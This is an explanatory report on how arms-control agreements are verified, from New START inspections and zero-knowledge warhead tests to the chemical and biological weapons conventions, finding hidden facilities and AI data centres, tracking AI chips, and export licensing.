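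New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to a State Department fact sheet (2010). Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only weapons not in service. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* lists 14 American and 12 Russian inspections by October of that treaty year.

Under New START, inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the base they wanted to see, after which the host had to stop moving missiles in or out. Officers at the base told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host's crew exposed the missile's front section and covered the objects inside, so that the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their exact shape. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector. The Union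 of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that New START was the first treaty to check the actual number of warheads on individual missiles. The earlier START treaty had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile and checked only that none carried more.

Checking one missile at a time can still deter large violations. Suppose one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner declared. A single random check would have a 10 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The real chance would be somewhat lower, because some inspections went to bomber bases. A government could reduce its risk of being caught by overloading only a few missiles, but it would gain little from doing so.

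The two governments also wrote New START's limits to keep inspectors out of the most sensitive places. Neither normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The governments agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The treaty did not track warheads in storage. It also ended START's permanent monitoring of missile factories, which had included a fence and a guarded gate where inspectors could weigh and measure large vehicles. The United States accepted this partly because Russia was by then adding fewer than ten missiles a year.

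### The end of inspections

New START inspections stopped by mutual agreement in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It gave formal notice of suspension on 28 February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia stopped exchanging data but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), and took countermeasures.

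Vladimir Putin's reasons for the suspension only partly fit the trade-off. When he announced it, he complained that the West wanted to inspect bases that Ukrainian drones had recently attacked, and he alleged that the West had helped with those attacks. This complaint reflects the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. But he also used the treaty to press demands that no change in the inspection rules would have met, namely that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms talks.

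American knowledge of the Russian arsenal became less exact. In January 2025 the State Department (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying, because Russia had withheld the required data. The department thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit during much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly. American intelligence could evidently still rule out a large build-up, but not a small one. The uncertainty is likely to grow as more time passes since the last inspections.

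New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer did not include verification. Donald Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally answered it. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia then said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. No legal limit now applies to either country's long-range nuclear weapons, and neither has a right to inspect the other's.

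The Trump administration wants a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and also restrains China. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they had set no timetable for the dialogue.

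Inspections may be harder for China to accept than for the United States or Russia. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger writes about possible talks in South Asia and the Middle East, where small nuclear forces make monitoring harder to reconcile with security. China's arsenal is larger than any in those regions but much smaller than the American or Russian one, so revealing the locations of a given number of missiles would leave a larger share of its forces exposed to attack.

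### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Short-range nuclear weapons usually sit in storage, so a treaty that limited them would have to count warheads that are not on missiles. Inspectors would also need to know whether an object in a container was a real warhead, since a cheat could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. Radiation measurements can show this, but detailed ones also reveal the warhead's design, which the nuclear powers do not want rivals or would-be proliferators to learn.

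One solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the secret measurement and displays only whether the object passes. A detector might check whether an object contains plutonium, whether it is of weapons quality, and whether there is more than an agreed minimum. A computer inside the barrier compares the readings with the agreed values, then switches on a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later jointly built a prototype.

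Both sides have to trust the same box. The host fears a hidden transmitter or memory chip that could leak the measurements, while the inspectors fear a hidden switch that could make the box show a green light for a dummy weapon. The inspectors cannot take the box away to examine it after it has measured a real weapon. They can ask for several identical boxes, choose one at random for the measurement and dismantle another, but tampering in a complex chip is hard to find.

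In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without ever recording secret information about them. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their test compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, for example one that inspectors have picked from a deployed missile and kept under seal.

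The host places the warhead between a source of fast neutrons and a bank of detectors. The detectors are tubes of gel containing droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so the bubbles would normally form a rough picture of its inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with bubbles that form a negative of the expected picture. If a genuine warhead should add 400 bubbles to one detector and 900 to another, the host puts 600 in the first and 100 in the second. After the test, both should contain about 1,000.

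The inspectors see only the final totals. If the warhead matches the reference, every detector shows about the same total, so the picture is blank. If the host has replaced the plutonium with something else, more or fewer neutrons get through, and some totals will be too high or too low.

A dishonest host could try to load the detectors with the negative of the fake. To prevent this, the inspectors have the host prepare two sets of detectors, then choose at random which set to use on the reference and which on the warhead being tested. If the host has made one set to match the fake, there is an even chance that the inspectors will use it on the reference, and both tests will fail. The host's chance of going undetected through five rounds is 1 in 32.

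Even random variation in the counts could leak information. The number of neutrons that reach a detector varies by roughly the square root of its average, so a count of 400 typically varies by 20 and a count of 900 by 30. If the preloads were exact, inspectors who repeated the test could use the size of the variation to work out how many neutrons had passed through. The host therefore varies the preloads at random in the same way, so that every total varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, whatever is inside the warhead.

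The test shows only that two objects match, so it depends on the reference being genuine. It also protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest and careful. If someone places a real warhead slightly out of alignment, the totals will differ and may reveal part of its shape.

The 2014 work relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method in a laboratory with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell when two arrangements differed. In 2018 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used stand-ins containing depleted uranium to demonstrate a related technique, which distinguishes isotopes with high-energy X-rays. Neither experiment used a real weapon. Researchers have since proposed cryptographic checks for inspecting AI data centres without exposing secrets.

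### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors of chemical plants have to protect commercial secrets as well as military ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. Because inspectors cannot measure intentions, the treaty also lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules.

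Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a chemical used in inks that is one step away from mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

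Governments declare the plants that handle more than set amounts of these chemicals, and many others that could switch to making them. The OPCW usually carries out about 240 industrial inspections a year. It gives at least two days' notice for Schedule 2 plants and five days for Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants. Inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so the OPCW would visit each one about once every 20 years on average, although it inspects the riskier ones more often.

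Chemical companies helped shape these rules. Vaynman and Volpe note that the companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, because chemical weapons have a narrow military role but the civilian industry is enormous. If inspectors take a sample, their instrument can run in a mode that shows only matches with a library of relevant chemicals and hides everything else in the sample. This mode is an information barrier and, unlike those for warheads, is in regular use.

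If routine visits cannot settle a suspicion, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only with a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours. The accused government must record the vehicles that leave the site and must give the inspectors some access within 108 hours of their arrival. It can use "managed access", which means covering sensitive equipment, switching off computers, or letting the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching every one, but it must then show in other ways that what it hides is innocent.

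No country has ever requested such an inspection. An accuser might have to reveal intelligence sources, might face a similar demand in return, and might give its opponent a victory if the inspectors found nothing. Four and a half days is also enough time to move a small laboratory, though perhaps not to remove every chemical trace. The right to request an inspection may deter some cheating, but the threat becomes less believable each year that no country uses it.

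The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of declared stockpiles. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them while OPCW inspectors watched. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last declared weapon in July 2023. The inspectors' task was easier because the owners wanted to be rid of the ageing weapons and had few secrets left to protect.

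As with nuclear safeguards, the OPCW could verify the destruction of only the weapons that governments declared. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The treaty's general ban covered Novichoks, but they were not on its schedules until members added them in 2019.

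Syria's declaration was a clearer failure. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International teams removed or destroyed all of the declared chemicals. But OPCW experts found traces of undeclared nerve agents and gaps in the records, and Syria changed its account repeatedly. By late 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the experts had raised were still open. Investigators for the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian government forces had used sarin again in 2017, in an attack that killed more than 80 people.

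The inspectors had uncovered the deception, but they could not make Bashar al-Assad's government correct it, and Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council. The OPCW gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In 2025 the new authorities let its teams visit undeclared sites. The OPCW had information about more than 100 places that might have been part of the programme.

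### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Members have agreed to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but only about half do so, and nobody checks the reports. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto.

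The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

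Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants, and a new organisation would make short visits to randomly selected sites among them. Members could also request investigations of suspicious facilities or disease outbreaks. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets, and negotiations soon collapsed. Other governments had objections too, and some, including China and Iran, wanted weaker export controls in return for accepting inspections.

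The American case against inspections rested on biology. A few microbes can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, and a stolen sample can be replaced the same way, so there is no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. A vaccine factory can make a weapon with much the same equipment, then destroy its cultures and sterilise its tanks before inspectors arrive. Visits that almost never find anything might falsely reassure governments. Inspections would also expose valuable microbial strains and production methods, and in biodefence laboratories they might show an enemy which diseases a country could not treat.

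The protocol's supporters, including many of America's European allies, did not expect it to find every secret laboratory. They thought that declarations and visits would force a cheating country to make its staff, purchases and buildings all fit a false story. The United States also had projects it wanted to keep secret. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American officials had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to see whether anyone would notice. The experiment supported the argument that such plants are hard to detect, but it also showed why other countries might want to inspect American biodefence work.

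Iraq offers the best evidence that biological inspections can work. In the 1990s, UN inspectors discovered that it had imported far more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. When they pressed for an explanation, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological weapons agents. It did not reveal that it had put them into weapons until the following month, after Saddam's son-in-law defected. But the UN Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country, and the inspectors had far greater powers than the 2001 draft protocol would have given them. The protocol would probably have made a large programme like the Soviet one harder to hide, but done little against a small group in a rented laboratory. Other controls, such as screening DNA orders, try to address that threat.

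Members returned to the question in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including through measures on compliance and verification. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and otherwise before the next review conference, due by 2027. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two less contentious proposals: a body to review new science and a fund to help members with peaceful biology and disease control. By the end of 2025 it had not agreed on a verification system. Every decision needs consensus, so a single government can block it.

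In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". Software might help spot inconsistencies in declarations, trade records and disease reports. Governments would still have to decide which of those records to share, and whether to allow laboratory visits when the records looked wrong.

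## Finding hidden facilities

Plutonium counts, missile inspections and visits to chemical plants all start from a list that the inspected government wrote. Inspectors who choose sites from that list will never pick one the government left off, however carefully they check the rest. The IAEA therefore checks both that a declaration is correct, meaning the listed material is there, and that it is complete, meaning the country has nothing more. Before 1991, Iraq's declarations passed the check for correctness but would have failed one for completeness.

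To test whether a country's declaration is complete, investigators need information from other sources. They can look for physical traces of a plant, compare what suppliers delivered with what the country declared, or talk to people who have worked there. Governments do much of this themselves. Arms control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and seismic sensors. Since 1972, the main American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties have barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring.

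### How Natanz and Fordow became known

Routine inspections did not reveal either of Iran's best-known enrichment plants. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Arak and Natanz, and described Natanz as a fuel factory. That December an American think tank published satellite images and concluded that Natanz was probably a centrifuge plant. IAEA inspectors confirmed this when they visited in February 2003. Western intelligence services may well have known about the site already. Iran said its agreement required it to declare a plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

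American, British and French intelligence services had watched the second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near Qom, for several years. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently after learning that the services had found it, and the three countries' leaders made it public four days later. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to supply a small weapons programme.

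Both discoveries came before the plant had enriched any uranium, so governments had time to respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But nobody can calculate a success rate from such cases, because the plants that intelligence services missed are not in the record.

### Detecting nuclear tests

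An explosion is much harder to hide than a building. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. But its organisation in Vienna already runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations. Of these, 170 record vibrations in the ground, 11 pick up sound in the oceans and 60 pick up very low-pitched sound in the air. The other 80 filter the air for radioactive particles, and about half of those also measure radioactive gas.

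Vibrations reach each seismic station at a different time, which lets analysts work out where and when they began. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake slides one mass of rock past another, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. But a large chemical explosion produces waves similar to those of a nuclear one. To prove that an explosion was nuclear, analysts need radioactive material, usually xenon gas that has seeped out of the test tunnel.

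The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and 22 seismic stations recorded it even though the network was only partly built. The sixth, in 2017, was more than a hundred times as powerful. Xenon detection was much less dependable. A station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan did so 55 days after the 2013 test. The network found none that it could firmly link to the other four.

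North Korea also announced its tests, so they are little evidence of whether the network would detect a test that a state tried to hide. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock produces a seismic magnitude of about 4.5. Setting it off in a large cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, as the United States found in 1966 with a smaller device in a salt cavern. Each whole step of magnitude is a tenfold change in the signal, so this could lower the magnitude to about 2.7, well below the level of roughly 3.5 that the network reliably detects across much of Europe and Asia. A state would still have to dig the cavity in secret and keep radioactive gas from escaping.

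### What satellites can show

Factories and laboratories give off much weaker signals. Syria's secret reactor at al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007, looked like a plain square building from above, and American officials became confident of its purpose only after they obtained photographs from inside. A centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year might draw only about 100 kilowatts, as much as a large supermarket. Inspectors can expose such a plant with cloth swipes, but somebody first has to tell them where to look.

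AI data centres are easier to see because they use so much electricity and have to get rid of the heat. Researchers usually measure their size in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia AI chip released in 2022. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A site that size needs substations and rows of cooling equipment, which analysts can count.

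The company xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The research group Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that Colossus could use 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure is 300 MW. Such estimates are rough. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the true capacity can be as little as half or as much as twice the calculated one, depending on fan speed. The group combines cooling estimates with regulatory filings and data on chips, and its *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha data centre has computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips.

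The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because they can look like many other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is more optimistic about sites above 10 MW. Such a site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs the kind of cooling plant normally found on much larger ones. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A large cooling plant on a small building is therefore a clue, but one that disappears as sites get smaller.

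| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Visibility if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually stands out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Nothing distinctive |

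The 10 MW figure is based on one small test of image-recognition software. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the software recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below. They accept that a better method, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. Searching a whole country also produces false alarms. If a country had a million industrial buildings and the software wrongly flagged only one in 1,000, inspectors would have 1,000 sites to rule out.

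### Heat, electricity and concealment

Heat shows whether a building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data centre unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The cooling units were in place, but the roof was uniformly cold, and the surveying company concluded that the unit was not yet running. A hostile state can refuse drones access to its airspace, however. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can make heat images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, but using them to monitor data centres is still largely a proposal.

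Electricity companies can look for hidden data centres among customers whose demand is high and nearly constant day and night. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, so the pattern is only a lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) judge it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried power lines. A government could also generate its own power, since some naval reactors produce 100 MW or more.

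More efficient chips will make the search harder. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of performance per watt improving by a factor of 1.6 a year. If that continues, new chips could do the work of 100,000 H100s on about 32 MW after three years and 12 MW after five. A cluster with that much computing power, which now needs as much electricity as a small city, would by then be close to the size at which the recognition software failed.

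A state might also try to hide a data centre under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate how much a 200 MW cluster would warm the water:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

A cluster 100 metres wide warms the water by about 0.3°C, assuming a mixing depth of 10 metres and a current of 0.17 metres per second. This is within the sea's natural variation. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 km, and ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch.

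Construction would be much easier to notice, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and analysts can track them. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Similar faults on the seabed could require repeated visits by ship or a large stock of spares. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would more likely use a mine or an ordinary-looking factory. Their figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and nobody has tested them by searching for a hidden site.

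### Balancing the chip supply

Investigators can also start with the chips, nearly all of which come from a few factories. The calculation resembles the one for material unaccounted for in a plutonium plant:

unaccounted for = made − retired − declared

The same calculation works for a single country, using chips delivered instead of chips produced. Suppose a country has received 1,000,000 chips, declares 950,000 and reports that it scrapped 30,000 broken ones. The 20,000 chips unaccounted for could fill a data centre of about 20 MW. If inspectors cannot confirm the scrapping, that number rises to 50,000, so owners would have to keep broken chips until inspectors had counted them.

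Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data showing 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't necessarily show where it is. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 per cent of the chips to particular sites, although it looked only for large sites.

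Small errors matter here, as they do with plutonium. A 1 per cent error in the production total is about 200,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000. Smuggling makes sales records even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US Congress cites a news investigation which found that smugglers who had been warned of an inspection copied the serial numbers of missing servers onto other machines. Inspectors therefore have to examine the hardware as well as the labels, unless the chips can report their location.

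Inspectors can separately check a company's declared chips against its power contracts. At 1.3 kW per chip, a company that declares 40,000 H100s should need about 52 MW. If it has contracted for 100 MW, it has to explain the other 48 MW. It may be planning to expand, which inspectors can check by looking for empty halls.

The most confident published estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has written a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Out of 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would still be missing. The group's *Additional Research for Plan A* describes its modelling of covert projects as a best guess on which team members had different intuitions. Keeping track of chips would become easier over time if inspectors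 followed every new chip from the factory, because a cheat would then have to rely on chips hidden before the agreement began, which would gradually wear out.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and defectors

A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting staff at Microsoft, which provided the computers. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷). With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. A government would choose those 30 for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the real chance might be much lower. Baker and colleagues add that AI could reduce the number of engineers a project needs, although people would probably still build and maintain the data centre.

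Informants face serious danger. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting informants by hiding them among their coworkers. The inspected country would regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspectors had secured, where everyone would stay for the same length of time. Inspectors could ask each person whether the official declarations matched what they knew, within limits both governments had set to protect trade secrets. They could also offer rewards and asylum.

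American financial regulators already reward whistleblowers, and paid them about $600 million in 2023. But those informants had the protection of American courts. Iraq is a closer precedent for a hostile state. Before the 2003 invasion, UN inspectors had the right to interview Iraqi scientists alone or abroad, but many scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, and the inspectors interviewed none abroad. The scientists who denied that Iraq still had banned weapons were telling the truth, but inspectors had no sure way to tell from the interviews whether a scientist was afraid or lying.

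Defectors can mislead as well. An Iraqi known as "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his account to argue for the war. He later admitted making it up. Testimony is most useful when it directs inspectors to something they can check, as the announcement about Natanz did. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable all these methods are, but note that governments could introduce them sooner than new monitoring hardware.

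### When intelligence becomes surveillance

These methods depend on spies, satellites and intercepted messages, so they still involve surveillance by intelligence agencies. But that surveillance can be aimed at a particular site and state, as when an agency photographs a tunnel near Qom or recruits an engineer who works in it. Collecting a whole country's phone records to find that engineer would expose millions of people who have nothing to do with the technology. The narrower approach works better for AI chips, which are specialised and need large buildings when used in large numbers, than for electricity, which everyone uses.

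The distinction is weakest for communications, because a cable that carries a weapons scientist's messages also carries other people's. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans under a law meant to help find terrorists. Some proposals for AI treaties would also monitor where researchers work, which might affect a few hundred specialists, or tens of thousands of people if governments defined the field broadly. In each case, only legal limits and outside oversight stop an agency from using what it learns for other purposes.

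Searching for hidden sites by their electricity use also fails as the sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to examine individually. Above 0.1 MW there are 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of ordinary businesses use at least as much power as a hidden site of that size, so a government relying on electricity records would have to search all of their accounts. If the equipment fitted in a house, the search would extend to people's homes. American police used heat cameras to find the lamps of indoor cannabis growers until the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that pointing one at a home was a search and generally required a warrant.

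## Export licences and supplier groups

Anyone building a secret weapons plant usually has to buy some of the equipment abroad, so governments can look for signs of the plant in order books and customs declarations, sometimes before construction begins. Their main tool is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer for a stated use.

### One machine's journey

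A jig grinder finishes holes and curves in hard metal to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. Toolmakers use it for moulds and dies, but it can also make parts for weapons. The US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Involved in Scheme to Export Dual-Use High Precision Jig Grinder* describes how a Latvian businessman travelled to Bridgeport, Connecticut, in August 2019 to complete the purchase of one.

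The seller of such a machine first has to classify it by checking whether it matches an entry on the government's control list. The lists describe products by performance, so a new brand name does not exempt a machine. For grinding machines, the main tests are how many axes can move together and how precisely the machine returns to the same position. The usual threshold for this precision is 1.1 micrometres, about a sixtieth of the width of a human hair. A manufacturer may test five machines of one model and declare a single figure for all machines of that model.

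Whether the seller needs a licence also depends on the destination. The seller could ship the Connecticut machine to any European Union country without one, but not to Russia, because the machine could be used in nuclear and defence programmes. To get a licence, the seller would have had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. The applicant names the buyer, the final user and the purpose. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by an American think tank, the bureau has nine days for a first review, other departments then have 30 days to advise, and committees settle any disagreement. Within 90 days the bureau must decide or refer the case to the president.

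During the review, officials look for signs that the buyer is lying. They check its name against lists of suspect companies and intelligence reports, and ask whether a business of that kind would need such a precise machine. They can send someone to inspect the workshop before they approve the sale. After the machine arrives, an official can visit to check that it is still there and that the buyer is using it as promised.

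Few buyers are visited before the Bureau of Industry and Security decides on an export licence. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries, of which only 54 took place before a licensing decision. The bureau handled about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 560 for every advance visit.

The jig grinder never went through a licence review, because the buyers told the seller that a Latvian company, CNC Weld, would use it. In fact, a broker with a company in Estonia had already arranged to sell it to a Russian company, which had sent him the money. American and Latvian officials intercepted the machine in Riga before it left for Russia. The conspirators forfeited about $826,000, and a US court sentenced the broker to 33 months in prison.

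### Catch-alls, re-exports and middlemen

The sale to Russia was illegal even though the machine could legally go to Latvia, because American rules still apply to controlled goods after they leave the United States. Anyone who wants to re-export the machine from Latvia to Russia needs an American licence, whatever their nationality. To enforce this rule, American officials have to learn of the resale, and they usually need help from the country where it takes place.

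A second rule covers goods that are not on any list. If the jig grinder were slightly too imprecise to be listed, a seller who knew it was going to a secret centrifuge plant would still need a licence. These "catch-all" controls stop buyers from ordering the model just below the threshold. They depend on what the exporter knows or suspects, or on a warning from the government, so they do little when a buyer deceives an honest seller. British officials used them 77 times in 2025 to stop unlisted goods from leaving the country, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

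Middlemen are the weak point because the licensing officer sees only the buyer on the form. A front company costs little to set up, and its owner can replace it as soon as officials blacklist it. Of the 508 individual licences that Britain refused in 2025, 437 involved a risk that someone would divert the goods to another user or purpose. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least a half share, but it suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

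A weapons programme that needs many controlled machines runs a greater risk of exposure than one that needs a single machine. Suppose officials visit one buyer in 20 at random and always recognise a front company. A smuggler who buys one machine has a 5 per cent chance of exposure, but one who buys 20 machines through 20 companies has a 64 per cent chance of having at least one company exposed (1 − 0.95²⁰). Officials should catch more smugglers if they choose suspicious buyers to visit, though a convincing workshop should reduce a smuggler's risk.

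Penalties for breaking export controls vary widely, and so does their deterrent effect. British courts convicted only two companies of breaking strategic export controls between 2021 and 2025, and fined one of them £660 for sending a controlled chemical to Pakistan. Out-of-court settlements were larger, with four in 2025 totalling about £4.3 million. American fines and forfeitures came to about $324 million that year, up from $16 million in 2024.

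Licensing also depends on having enough staff. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), US senators complained that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff and that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. The bureau gives the same figure for 2025 but compares it with 60 days in 2024 and notes a 43-day government shutdown. On these figures, most of the slowdown since 2023 came before 2025.

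### Four groups of suppliers

If one country refuses to sell a machine, the buyer may get it from another. Supplier countries have therefore formed four groups that agree on common control lists and share information about suspicious buyers. Most members also promise to consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused, at least for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology.

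| Group | Founded | What prompted it | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes | 48 |
| Australia Group (chemical and biological) | 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, with ingredients partly from Western companies | 42 and the EU |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Rocket programmes in countries such as India and Iraq that could lead to nuclear missiles | 35 |
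| Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) | 1996 | The end of the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, and Iraq's arms purchases before it invaded Kuwait | 42 |

Supplier groups have revised their controls after failures. The Nuclear Suppliers Group at first focused on specialised nuclear equipment, which members may export only under safeguards. After inspectors found ordinary-looking imported machine tools in Iraq's weapons programme, the group added a list of dual-use equipment in 1992.

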